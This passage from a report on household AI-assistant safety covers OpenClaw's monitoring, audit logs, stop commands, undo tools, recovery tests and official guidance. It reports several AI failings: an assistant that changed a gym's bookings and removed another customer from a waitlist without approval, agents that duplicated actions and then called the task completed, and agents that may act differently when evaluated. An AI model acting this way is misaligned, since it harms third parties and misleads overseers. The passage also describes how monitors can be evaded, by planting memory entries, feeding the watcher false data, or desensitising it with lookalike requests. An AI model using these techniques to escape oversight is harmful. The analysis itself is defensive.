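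Gruber and Hilgert do not report what share of their known sequence they could reconstruct. They also knew what they were looking for, which made the task easier than a real investigation. A better test would have one team use an assistant for a week, including a few failures, and a second team try to work out what happened from the disk alone. The study left out phones and other companion devices, so it doesn't show whether a command can be traced as far as a lock. OpenClaw has since moved its transcripts from text files to a database, so investigators will have to adapt the published file locations.

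### Who watches the assistant

A log helps only if someone examines it. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, March 2026) describes a security package for OpenClaw that automates much of this work. It includes a plugin that records the owner's instructions, the raw text sent to the model, and the model's replies and tool calls. The plugin would fill the largest gap that Gruber and Hilgert found, but it would also create a file containing nearly everything the assistant has read.

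The plugin also stores fingerprints of the configuration file, AGENTS.md and SOUL.md, and flags unauthorised changes to them. It does not fingerprint MEMORY.md or USER.md, although researchers misled live assistants by planting false entries in both. Both files change constantly in normal use, so a simple fingerprint check would keep raising false alarms.

ClawKeeper can also have the assistant inspect itself on a schedule. This may catch a careless setting or a suspicious new skill, but the inspection is not independent, because if an attacker has misled the model, that same model carries it out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could tell the assistant to remove its safety skills. This would presumably remove the self-audit too.

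The main proposal is a watcher, a second copy of OpenClaw that does no tasks for the owner. It receives a live stream of the first assistant's messages and tool calls, and when it detects danger, it signals the first assistant to pause and ask the owner. This improves on self-inspection because an instruction to the first assistant can't uninstall the watcher.

The watcher still gets its information from plugins inside the assistant it monitors, so an attacker who disables or alters them can cut off or falsify that information. The pause also works only if the monitored assistant responds to the signal. In the local version, both copies run on the same computer, where a malicious script might reach either one's files. Hosting the watcher on a remote server protects its files but sends the household's conversations to that server.

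In tests with the model GLM-5, ClawKeeper stopped 123 of 140 attacks, according to two human reviewers. It stopped 85% to 90% of the attacks in each category, while the best rival tool stopped 45% to 70%. These scores are for the whole package. Each of the seven categories had only 20 attacks, and none covered false information sent to the watcher. All 140 cases were attacks, so the test doesn't show how often ClawKeeper would interrupt ordinary work.

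In a separate trial, the watcher's success rate rose from about 90% to 95% as it processed 100 attacks and updated its own memory. It also adjusted how readily it asked for confirmation, partly to avoid needless interruptions. An attacker might exploit this by sending many harmless requests that resemble the planned attack, until the watcher stops asking for confirmation of such requests.

A much simpler monitor for doors would be more independent. A small program on another machine could read the lock's history from the hub through a read-only account and compare each unlocking with the approved visits. It wouldn't need a language model, so text planted in an email couldn't mislead it.

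### What the log reveals about the household

The same records would be useful to a burglar. The sample record shows that the owner was out at three on a Tuesday and let the plumber in remotely, and a few months of records would show which afternoons the house is usually empty. The records also cover people who never agreed to be tracked, such as the son coming home late or a lodger with overnight guests.

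Leaving message text out of the log protects privacy only partly. OpenClaw replaces account and conversation identifiers in its message records with coded versions, but it keeps the key in the same database. Anyone who can read that database can test likely identifiers until one matches. OpenClaw describes the method as "correlation, not anonymization". Fingerprints in a hash chain have a similar weakness, because an intruder who has them can try "front door unlocked" with every minute of the day until a fingerprint matches. Adding a long random value to each entry prevents this, provided the intruder doesn't have that value.

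An owner can encrypt the outside copy so that the gateway can add records but only she can read them. She can also delete old entries without breaking the chain if she keeps the last deleted entry's fingerprint as the new starting value. It seems reasonable to keep door and payment records for a few months and the full text of model inputs for a week or two, since the model inputs contain far more private material.

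### Alerts an owner will read

Nobody will read 100,000 log rows, so an owner relies on alerts, and even an accurate monitor can produce too many. If a household assistant made 200 calls a day and its monitor wrongly flagged 0.4% of them, as Anthropic's automated reviewer did, the owner would receive about 290 false alarms a year and perhaps one alert about a real danger. She would probably start to dismiss alerts the way people dismiss approval requests, although none of these studies tested alerts on household owners.

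It would be better to send alerts for only a few events, such as an unlocking with no matching approval, a change to the permission policy or a break in the hash chain. The owner can act on "Side door unlocked at 15:12, no approval found", but she will probably dismiss a vague alert such as "unusual activity detected". The alert should come from the second machine through an account that the assistant can't use, because a manipulated assistant could delete a warning from its own chat. That machine should also send an alert when records stop arriving, because the owner could otherwise mistake a crashed gateway for a period without activity.

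## Stopping, undoing and recovering: mechanisms and fault tests

An owner who receives the alert "Side door unlocked at 15:12, no approval found" will want to stop the assistant before it does anything else. If she is away from home, the quickest way is to message it in the chat she uses to give it orders, but the effect depends heavily on the message's exact wording.

### Two routes for a message

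By default, OpenClaw adds an ordinary message, like "wait, not today" in the plumber's case, to the current run as more text for the model, which still has to read it correctly and comply. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, it adds the message only after running the whole batch of tool calls that the model has just requested. If that batch deletes 200 emails, "wait, not those" arrives after they are gone. However, OpenClaw's description of the agent loop lets the software skip calls in the batch that haven't started, so an owner shouldn't count on either behaviour.

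Some runs can't accept new text, so a message sent during one waits until the run ends. An owner can also choose to queue every message. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, a queue holds 20 messages per session by default. If more arrive, the software drops the oldest and keeps only a summary of them, so the model could receive an early "not today" only as a paraphrase.

If the whole message is "stop", "halt", "please stop" or another phrase listed in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, OpenClaw aborts the run without sending the message to the model. The command "/stop" does the same. The match has to be exact, so "Stop, he cancelled" would go to the model as ordinary text.

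The list of stop phrases was much shorter when Summer Yue tried to save her inbox. Version 2026.2.24, released shortly after her posts, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which she had sent without effect, and began to accept capitals with exclamation marks (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention her. Owners can test a phrase on their own installation by starting a long, harmless task and sending it.

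The gateway cancels queued messages before it aborts the active run, because otherwise the next request could start as soon as that run ended. An optional "interrupt" setting makes any new message abort the current run. OpenClaw's documentation labelled this setting "legacy" in May but now lists it as a normal choice. The setting makes a correction more certain to take effect, but a message that only adds information, such as "he'll be ten minutes late", would also abort the run.

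A successful stop applies to only one session. OpenClaw runs scheduled jobs in a separate queue, so a stop sent in the chat may not affect one that has already started. Programs that the command tool has left running in the background also continue. OpenClaw's instructions for ending one of these programs are to ask the agent to kill it, which is a poor method if the agent is at fault.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) turns these requirements into rules that a developer can test. A harness is the software around the model. The core rule for stopping is that no new tool call or model request should start after a stop. Joshi's own program, Crewroom, passed the tests of that rule but failed the wider checklist item on stopping, along with 13 of the other 29 items. Joshi graded the program himself and says the list does not rank products. Still, if the developer who wrote the rules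 couldn't satisfy them all, an owner has little reason to assume that her assistant does.

### What each kind of stop leaves running

| Action | What it halts | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop phrase in the chat | The current run and queued messages in that session | Background programs, scheduled jobs, commands already sent |
| Killing the gateway | All its runs, channels and scheduled jobs | Separate programs, the hub's own automations, commands already sent |
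| Revoking the assistant's credential on the hub | New commands to the hub | The assistant's access to email and payments, devices already running |
| Cutting power to a device | That device, if it has no battery | The assistant, which can still use other devices |

Killing the gateway is the most complete way to stop the assistant, but it also interrupts everything else. *SafeClaw-R* (2026) describes a case in which someone restarted the gateway to fix a Telegram pairing problem, which ended the active session and disrupted other conversations. The paper's remedy was to run the coding agent in a separate terminal session so that it would keep running through a gateway restart. Killing the gateway then no longer stops that agent, so an owner who adopts the remedy needs a second way to stop it.

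For an owner at work, revoking the assistant's account on the home-automation hub may be the best first step after sending a stop phrase. She can do this from the hub's app if the hub allows remote access, and it blocks new door commands even if a background program is still running. Revoking the account doesn't switch off a heater that is already on. Cutting the heater's power will, but cutting power to a garage door may leave it half open.

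### Which actions can be undone

Stopping the assistant prevents further harm, but whether the owner can repair the harm already done depends on the action. She can usually reverse a file change by restoring a saved copy. She can often only compensate for a payment, because a refund returns the money but may not cover a resulting overdraft fee. She can't reverse an email to a stranger, because deleting the sender's copy doesn't remove it from the recipient's inbox.

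*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides these further into five classes and suggests a policy for each. The household examples in the table were added for this report.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading the thermostat | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Editing a shopping list that has a saved copy | Act, then notify |
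| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Booking a visit with a $20 cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Unlocking a door | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | Emailing the alarm code to a stranger | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if the software has a full record of the earlier state, the assistant can restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Unlocking a door fails the last condition if somebody has already walked in, even though relocking it takes only a second.

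Waghmare and Sufi place every change to a physical state in R3. Taken literally, their scheme would require approval each time the assistant switched on the hall light. An owner can move an action to a lower class if she records a reason, and a household would need to do that for lamps.

Sorting actions this way is also more subjective than the table makes it look. The paper's registry classifies 536 tools. One of the paper's authors rated a sample of them with help from an AI system. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the registry, and another 67 put the tool in a higher class. Much of the disagreement was about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, which depend on the household as much as on the tool.

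The classes didn't reduce the number of approval requests either. When Waghmare and Sufi applied them to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, their system would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires approval before every write.

### Staging, snapshots and compensation

Some actions can be undone only if the software prepared for this beforehand. Staging keeps changes apart from the real data until someone accepts them, as with a draft email. A snapshot records a set of files at one moment so that the owner can return to that version. Delayed deletion moves a file to a bin and removes it for good only after some days or weeks, so the owner can recover it if they notice the loss in time. If none of these is possible, a compensating action, such as a cancellation or a follow-up email that corrects the first, can offset the effect.

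Restoring a snapshot can erase work done after it was taken. Suppose the assistant garbles a shared shopping list at ten, the son adds three items at eleven, and the owner restores the copy from before the mistake at noon. The list looks right to her, but the son's items are gone. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight cases that had any. Software that compared three versions of the file kept the later work in all eight, though in the four where both edits touched the same line, it left the conflict for a person to resolve. They found a similar problem in a database, where removing a table the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched the original exactly, even though the row was lost. A good recovery test therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and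 that later work is still there.

People also disagree about what a good repair looks like. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a user study in which preferences varied with context, and uses the results to train a model that ranks recovery plans. If the assistant has sent a client an angry email, one owner might want an immediate apology, while another would rather phone the client. The assistant should propose a compensating action and wait for the owner's approval, because a second unwanted email can't be undone either.

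### YoloFS, a file system with an undo function

YoloFS is the most developed of these tools for files. Zhong and colleagues built it in response to their 290 reports of damaged files. It sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary file system and has three mechanisms.

The first is staging. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and leaves the original unchanged. The agent sees its changes as if they had been made to the original files. At the end of the session, the user reviews the differences and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit changes itself.

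The second is snapshots with "travel". By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent sees an unexpected effect, it can travel back to an earlier snapshot and try another way. YoloFS keeps the abandoned versions, so the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake.

The third is progressive permission. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS checks file access before allowing it. When a command tries to access a file that no rule covers, the command pauses and the user sees the file's path and whether the command wants to read or write. The user's answer can become a lasting rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access.

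The researchers tested whether agents would notice hidden damage by writing 11 tasks in which a routine command did something destructive. In one, for example, running a code-checking program also deleted source files. Claude Code received no warning. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted changes that looked like part of the job, including a deployment script's deletion of the source folder after copying it. Those changes stayed in staging, where a user could still reject them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks and asked the user about the other.

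The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to notice. In a folder with 10,000 family photographs, the agent may not detect that a command has also removed 40 of them, and the owner may also miss the loss in the review.

A second test used 112 routine tasks, such as copying or searching files. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, while the average number of times the user had to step in fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task with YoloFS. Another coding agent, Codex, also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS and completed every task. The test program always answered "allow", so these figures measure how often users would be interrupted, not how well they would judge the requests.

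YoloFS currently runs only on Linux, and the researchers connected it to coding agents, not to OpenClaw. More fundamentally, it handles only files. When a command sends an email or tells the hub to open a door, the effect happens on another machine, where YoloFS has no earlier version to restore. YoloFS could help earlier, by asking the owner before a program reads the file that holds the hub's access token.

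Rolling back only part of a system can leave its parts inconsistent. If the owner restores yesterday's files but the assistant's conversation still shows the work as done, the assistant may build on files that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's context and its working environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt. It can't undo actions outside that environment. According to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), AgentRewind replays the recorded results of those actions from a log, so an agent that returns to a point before a payment gets the old receipt instead of paying again.

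### When the recovery does the damage

Many everyday failures leave a task half done, and the assistant then tries to finish it. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) measured how often this makes things worse. They looked for programs that crashed after some of their changes had taken effect, using recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for shopping, email, payments and similar tasks. The failures arose naturally from code the agents had written.

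Of 143 such cases, 30 led to a harmful recovery, which corresponds to about 25% of cases in the full collection (95% interval 16% to 34%). In 20 of the 30, the agent repeated something that had already happened; in four it deleted data, and in six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. None of the agents had repaired the harm by the end of the run. Nearly all the cases involved the shopping app, and many came from older models such as GPT-4 Turbo, so the rate may not hold for a current household assistant. The newer group of models had a rate of 15%, most of it from one small model.

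#### A garage door that reopens

Repeating an action can do harm if the command reverses a device's state. Suppose a garage door has a single "toggle" command that closes the door if it is open and opens it if it is closed. At 10 p.m., the owner asks the assistant to close the garage.

| Time | Event | Door |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00:00 | Assistant sends "toggle" | Open |
| 22:00:15 | Door finishes closing, but the hub's reply is lost | Closed |
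| 22:00:30 | Assistant stops waiting and reports a timeout internally | Closed |
| 22:00:31 | Assistant sends "toggle" again | Opening |
| 22:00:46 | Hub confirms the command, and the assistant writes "Garage closed" | Open all night |

The simplest remedy is to replace "toggle" with "set to closed". Repeating that command does nothing to a closed door. Such a command is called idempotent, meaning that carrying it out twice has the same result as carrying it out once.

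If the opener accepts only a "toggle" command, the software can give each request a unique number and reuse that number when it retries. The hub can then discard repeats, as OpenClaw's gateway does. Alternatively, the assistant can check the door sensor before it retries.

The state check is the weakest of the three. Suppose the assistant is trying to close a door, but its first "toggle" is stuck in the hub's queue. The sensor correctly shows that the door is open, so the assistant sends a second "toggle", which closes it. The delayed command then arrives and reopens it. Li proves that no amount of checking removes this danger. Until the delayed command takes effect, the assistant cannot tell whether it is late or lost. An assistant that retries after a lost command will therefore also retry after a late one, unless it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long before checking.

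| What happened to the first command | Toggle, retried blindly | Toggle, after a state check | Toggle with a request number | "Set to closed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| It worked, but the reply was lost | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| It was delayed and arrives after the retry | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| The network delivered it twice | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |

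The table assumes that each movement finishes before the next command arrives and that the hub checks the numbers. A delayed "set to closed" command can also arrive after the son has opened the garage to drive out, and the door will then start closing on him. Each command therefore needs an expiry time, and the door needs its own obstacle sensor.

Li's experiments show the same pattern in simulated services for payments, email and office work. When a confirmation was lost, the strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs if an immediate check could show what had happened, but in 56% if the request was still on its way. When the network delivered requests twice, the action happened twice in 74% of runs. In a separate comparison, letting every write accept a request number cut duplicates from 28% of runs to 4%. Among the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as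 completed in 90%.

The software should generate the number, because a model may not reuse it when it retries a command. In a small trial by Trofimov and Novikov, with 17 cases and one local model, numbers chosen by the model made no detectable difference because it gave the same operation a new number when it retried. If the number is derived from the content of the command, the hub would ignore a legitimate repeat, such as "Unlock the front door" on Thursday after the same request on Tuesday.

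Checking the device's state is still useful for reporting the result, because a request number can't show that a bicycle stopped the door halfway. But the assistant also has to recognise a bad reading. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents with faulty tool results, including timeouts and out-of-date values. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the worst passed 77. When agents failed, it was usually because they confidently used the wrong information.

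### Restarting after a crash

A crash may also erase the assistant's record of what it was doing. If the gateway stops just after sending "toggle", the restarted assistant must determine that it sent the command and whether the door moved. Joshi's rule, already recommended for the audit log, is to record every action with an outside effect before running it.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested this by crashing an agent's software at chosen points and comparing its records with what had happened in a separate database. The full version, which kept an action log, numbered its requests and checked the database after a restart, never repeated an action in 200 crash and repeat trials. Each of three simpler versions did so 117 times. Removing the check after restart caused no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the software couldn't tell whether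 the action had happened. With a garage door, the software wouldn't reopen the door by repeating the command, but the owner wouldn't know whether it had closed.

The full version handled about a seventh as many actions as the simplest one in the same time, though a household that sends a few dozen commands a day would hardly notice. The full version also refused to mark an action as finished without proper evidence, so when Xu made the evidence fail to save, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved. Xu's paper is a preprint by a single author, who built both the software and the database, so a real hub could well behave worse.

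#### Jobs that wake up late

Scheduled jobs can cause trouble after a restart even if nothing crashed in the middle of an action. Willison noted in February that if the computer is asleep when a task is due, Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for general computer work, runs the task automatically when the computer wakes. This is convenient for a weekly report, but if an assistant did the same with "unlock the front door at three" and the computer woke at seven, it would unlock the door four hours late, after the expected visitor had left.

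Every job that reduces security should therefore have a latest start time as well as a start time. The permission policy for the plumber's visit would also catch this case, because it blocks unlocking the door after 15:30. But a missed job that returns a device to its safe state, such as "lock the door" or "turn off the heater", should usually run as soon as the assistant is back, after a check that nobody has changed the device in the meantime.

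OpenClaw's February release fixed two related faults. Periodic check-ins could pile up behind a busy session and run later, when they were out of date. In an add-on for phone calls, a repeated message from the telephone company could trigger the same action twice. After an unexpected restart, a cautious gateway would hold all overdue jobs, send the owner a list and run only those that make the house safer.

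### Restoring memory files and credentials

Recovering from tampering is harder than recovering from a crash because a compromised assistant works normally while following somebody else's instructions. OpenClaw's guidance for a suspected break-in is to contain it, replace credentials, audit the system and collect evidence. Copying the data folder as soon as the gateway is off makes sense, because cleaning up will change the files that show what happened.

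To restore MEMORY.md and the other persistent files, the owner needs a copy from before the tampering, kept where the assistant can't write. The newest backup may already contain the false entry, so she has to check the audit log for when it appeared. Restoring the whole file would also lose everything legitimate the assistant has learned since, just as the noon restore lost the son's shopping. She can avoid this by comparing the two versions and accepting changes line by line, which takes longer, but these files are usually short enough for that.

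The false entry may survive in an open conversation or a compaction summary, and the assistant could write it back into the clean file. After the restore, the owner should start new sessions and remove any skills and scheduled jobs she doesn't recognise. She can then use a test account to request the action the attacker targeted, such as sending an email, and check outside the chat that no hidden copy goes out. None of the recovery experiments covered a poisoned assistant, so it is unknown how often such a clean-up succeeds.

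The owner should replace credentials rather than restore them, since restoring an old key would also restore the attacker's access. She should revoke the old ones immediately, from another device, but put new ones on the computer only after cleaning it, or a malicious script could read them. OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) lists commands, added in February, that audit the stored secrets, apply new ones and reload them. She should also confirm that each old credential fails. If the alarm code was in USER.md or in any chat, she has to change it at the alarm panel as well.

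## Assurance: test statistics, formal models and official requirements

Suppose an owner has cleaned up a compromised assistant, sent one test email and found no hidden copy. This is limited evidence that the cleanup worked, because an assistant that secretly copies nine emails in ten would still pass a single test one time in ten. To justify a claim from test results, she needs some arithmetic and an argument about the situations that nobody tested.

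### From an error rate to a year at home

An assistant that carries out 20 commands a day carries out 7,300 a year, so an error rate of 0.1% means about seven errors a year. That many errors would be a reason to get rid of the assistant if they involved doors, but only a nuisance if they involved lamps.

Errors also build up within a task. If a task has twenty steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99^20). Raising that to 99% would require each step to succeed about 99.95% of the time. An assistant that notices and corrects its own mistakes would do better.

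A confirmation step catches some of the errors before they do harm:

```
expected harmful actions = N × p × (1 − q)
```

N is the number of commands, p is the share that would do harm if they ran, and q is the share of those that a person catches at confirmation. The table uses N = 7,300 and p = 0.1%, with values of q from the experiments on confirmation steps.

| Who checks | Share caught (q) | Harmful actions a year |
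|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 7.3 |
| Testers in Anthropic's experiment | 13.6% | 6.3 |
| Yan's participants who answered every question | 59.6% | 2.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues' participants with the best interface | 75.8% | 1.8 |

The last column is only a rough guide because these rates come from simulated work and some of the actions that participants let through were harmless. It also assumes that q stays the same however many questions the owner answers, but in Anthropic's experiment q fell as testers answered more requests.

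Reducing N is more dependable. If the permission policy refuses every unlock command except one for each of ten approved visits a year, the same error rate gives 0.01 wrong unlocks a year before the owner checks anything. This assumes the assistant is as accurate with doors as with everything else, which only tests with doors could show.

### How many clean tests support a claim

If an assistant's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

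```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n
```

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit with 95% confidence. If the true rate were above that limit, fewer than one run in 20 would have no failures. The approximation is too high for very short runs, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Clean run | Trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The right door on four Tuesdays | 4 | 53% |
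| Each attack designed to get round ZoneClaw | 15 | 18% |
| A malicious instruction offered to ZoneClaw's gatekeeper | 30 | 9.5% |
| Crash and repeat trials of Xu's full recovery software | 200 | 1.5% |
| What a claim of one failure in 10,000 needs | About 30,000 | 0.01% |

At 20 commands a day, 30,000 commands take just over four years. A single failure raises the number needed to about 47,000. No household will run such a test, and a developer who runs it on a simulator still has to show that the results hold for real devices.

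### Where the formula stops working

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that later use resembles them. An attacker deliberately breaks the second assumption. Thirty thousand ordinary commands may not include any planted emails, and an attacker who finds wording that works can send it to every owner. Researchers can measure how often particular attacks succeed, but they can't combine that result with a count of ordinary commands to get one overall failure rate.

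Several commands can also fail from one cause. If the gateway's clock is an hour slow, every scheduled job that day runs late. In the extreme case where all 20 of a day's commands succeed or fail together, 30,000 commands amount to 1,500 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.01% to 0.2%.

Safeguards can share a weakness. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but only about 5% of those the automated reviewer had missed. That was just six refusals, but it suggests that the commands the software missed were also harder for people to spot. Multiplying the two miss rates, as if the checks were independent, would have overstated how well they worked together.

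Updates limit how long a test result remains useful. According to IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), a guide to OpenClaw from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the project had released more than 100 updates by 27 April, five months after the first version. At that rate, about 1,000 updates would arrive during the four-year test. Most would probably not affect a given command, but the owner couldn't tell which ones did without testing again. The company that supplies the model may also replace it.

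*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. It also describes existing security evaluations as sensitive to minor changes in wording and only partly representative of real use.

An owner or developer can still learn much from a few hundred trials by dividing them among the conditions most likely to cause trouble. Three hundred long conversations without a failure would put the failure rate in long conversations below about 1%, and 300 failure-free trials with an unreachable hub would put the same limit on the failure rate in that condition. To support a claimed failure rate as low as one in 10,000, it is more practical to move the decision out of the model and into software that people can check in other ways.

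### What OpenClaw's formal models check

A formal model precisely describes the states a system can be in and the steps between them. OpenClaw's developers wrote theirs in a language called TLA+. A program called TLC then checks every state the model can reach within set limits against stated rules.

One rule limits how many strangers can have pairing requests waiting. Suppose the limit is three and two requests are waiting when two more people write at the same moment. If the software checks the count for both people before it records either request, it accepts both, and four requests are waiting. An ordinary test might never produce that timing, but TLC tries every order of events in the model.

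Many of the rules also have a deliberately faulty model, in which TLC should find the error. This checks the test itself, because a rule that passes even in the faulty model isn't detecting anything.

The middle column below follows OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)*. The last column gives an example of harm that could occur even if the property held.

| Part of the system | Property checked | Harm still possible |
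|---|---|---|
| Gateway access | A token or password blocks attackers who lack it | An attacker guesses a weak password |
| Commands on nodes | The command must be on the gateway's list, with live approval if configured, and nobody can reuse an approval | The owner approves a dangerous command, or never switched approvals on |
| Pairing | Requests expire and stay within the limit, even when they overlap | The owner approves the wrong person |
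| Group chats | An unauthorised control command can't bypass the requirement to mention the assistant | A permitted member asks for something harmful |
| Separate conversations | Under an isolating setting, different people's direct messages stay apart unless the owner links them | Two people in separate conversations still share the same tools |
| Repeated deliveries | The gateway doesn't process a messaging service's retry twice | The hub carries out one command twice |

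The models don't cover the full program. A developer could change the code without updating the model, and TLC would still report success. A model that treated checking and running a command as one step would also miss a fault like the one on GitLab's list that let a node run a different command from the one it had checked. The results also depend on correct installation and settings, and many of the problems in earlier sections began with a wrong setting.

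Outsiders can't currently repeat the checks either, so the published results are the developers' own account of their tests. OpenClaw says the repository containing the models is not publicly accessible, and no automatic process reruns the models when the main code changes.

None of the properties concerns the language model's judgement. The formal models can support the claim that nobody can reuse an old approval to run a command on a node, but not that the assistant understood "three" or chose the right door. The pairing limit can be checked exhaustively because the rule is short and exact, but nobody has a comparably exact definition of what "lock up when he leaves" should mean in every home.

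### An assurance case for lights and heating

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write long ones for railways and aircraft, but a household could fit a useful one on a page if the use is narrow enough.

Suppose the owner wants the assistant to control the lights in two rooms and on the stairs, and the thermostat for the central heating. She excludes locks, the alarm and plug-in heaters. A small program holds the hub's credential and passes on only the permitted commands, and the assistant has no tool for running other commands. Her claim is this:

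*Whatever message the assistant receives, and whatever its model decides, it cannot open a door, disarm the alarm or set the heating outside 16 to 23 degrees, and residents can always work the lights by hand.*

To find the hazards, she can borrow from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend for agents. For each command, the analyst asks what happens if it is never sent, is sent when it shouldn't be, is sent at the wrong time, ends too soon or lasts too long. For the heating, a missing "on" command could leave a baby cold or let the pipes freeze. A list of forbidden commands would miss this hazard because it arises when the assistant sends no command.

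| Hazard | Safeguard | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens a door or disarms the alarm | The program that holds the credential rejects everything except the listed commands | Request each forbidden action, including through hub routines, and compare the result with the hub's history |
| The heating gets too hot or too cold | The thermostat stores its own limits | Send values just inside and just outside the limits |
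| The assistant crashes on a cold night | The thermostat follows its own schedule | Stop the gateway, disconnect the internet and watch the temperature for a day |
| Someone is left on dark stairs | The wall switch works without the hub | Use the switch while the hub is off |
| A planted message takes control of the model | All of the limits above still apply | Have the assistant read planted instructions and check that no device goes outside its limits |

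IMDA recommends the same kind of test, in which users deliberately attempt disallowed actions to confirm that the restrictions hold. It also advises setting the pass criteria before testing, so that nobody can reinterpret a poor result afterwards. OpenClaw publishes a strict starting configuration that accepts only local connections and denies the tools for running commands and handling files. The owner can then add one tool limited to the lights and heating.

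This case doesn't need 30,000 trials, because the safety claim doesn't depend on the model being right. A fixed rule should give the same answer to the same request, so repeating one forbidden command a thousand times shows little more than sending it once. It is better to try each route to the door. The rule of three is still useful for a separate claim about convenience. If 300 varied requests all lead to the right light or temperature, she can say that fewer than about 1% go wrong under those conditions. At 20 requests a day, the 300 requests take 15 days.

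The written case should also list the changes that void it. A new model voids the result from the 300 requests because it may misread different requests. The refusal tests remain valid, since the model plays no part in enforcing the rules. A new skill can void the entire case if its script can read the hub's credential. An update to the program that holds the credential can also void the entire case, as can a change that makes a permitted routine also unlock the door. The case also lapses if the household changes, since 16 degrees may suit a healthy adult but not a newborn.

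An owner who wants the convenience may not look very hard for weaknesses in her own argument. She could ask someone else in the house, such as a teenage son, to spend an evening trying to make the assistant do something forbidden.

### Official advice to organisations and individuals

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published the guidance in May 2026, mainly for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and businesses. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

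Some of their recommendations conflict with OpenClaw's defaults. The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval, and they want every high-impact action to require it beforehand. They also say agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to their logs. An organisation that follows the guidance therefore first has to switch on OpenClaw's command approvals and restrict the agent's changes to its own settings.

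The guidance is less clear about whether an approved but consequential action is acceptable. It restricts agents to low-risk tasks but also describes approval steps for high-stakes ones. On a strict reading, an assistant should not unlock a front door, even for an expected plumber and with the owner's consent. A looser reading would allow this if a person approves each unlocking and the software enforces the approval.

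In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) extended the advice to individuals after an incident that ABC News had reported. Without approval, an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The agency now advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review and approve their actions, particularly where other people may be affected. Lights and heating would probably count as low-risk, though the agency does not list household devices.

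Singapore's advice is more specific to OpenClaw. IMDA tells individuals not to use it for financial transactions or sensitive personal data, or install it on a main computer that holds such data. It recommends keeping the stop control and the logs where the agent can't change them. It also asks users to test whether confirmation works during a long task and what the assistant does after a refusal. In its example, a user asks OpenClaw to "clean up the folder", and OpenClaw should pause, show a preview and wait before deleting anything.

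### Restrictions and guidance in China

China gave the public advice and state bodies stricter instructions. In March 2026, government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Some notices banned it on office computers and on personal phones using the company's network, while others only required prior approval. One source said a ban extended to the families of military personnel.

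Parashuraman (2026), in *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, noted that Bloomberg relied on unnamed people describing notices the authorities had not published, and that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. If the account is accurate, the notices would bind staff through their employers. They are not a general ban on OpenClaw, and several local governments were offering subsidies to companies that built on it.

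Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026) reproduces recommendations that the industry ministry's vulnerability platform published the same month. The title refers to six things to do and six to avoid when using the "lobster", a Chinese nickname for OpenClaw. For personal assistants that people reach through messaging apps, the platform recommends that owners allow access only to necessary folders, encrypt connections and stored keys, and either prohibit dangerous commands or require a second confirmation. The platform also warns against skills that ask the user to download a ZIP file, run a shell script or enter a password.

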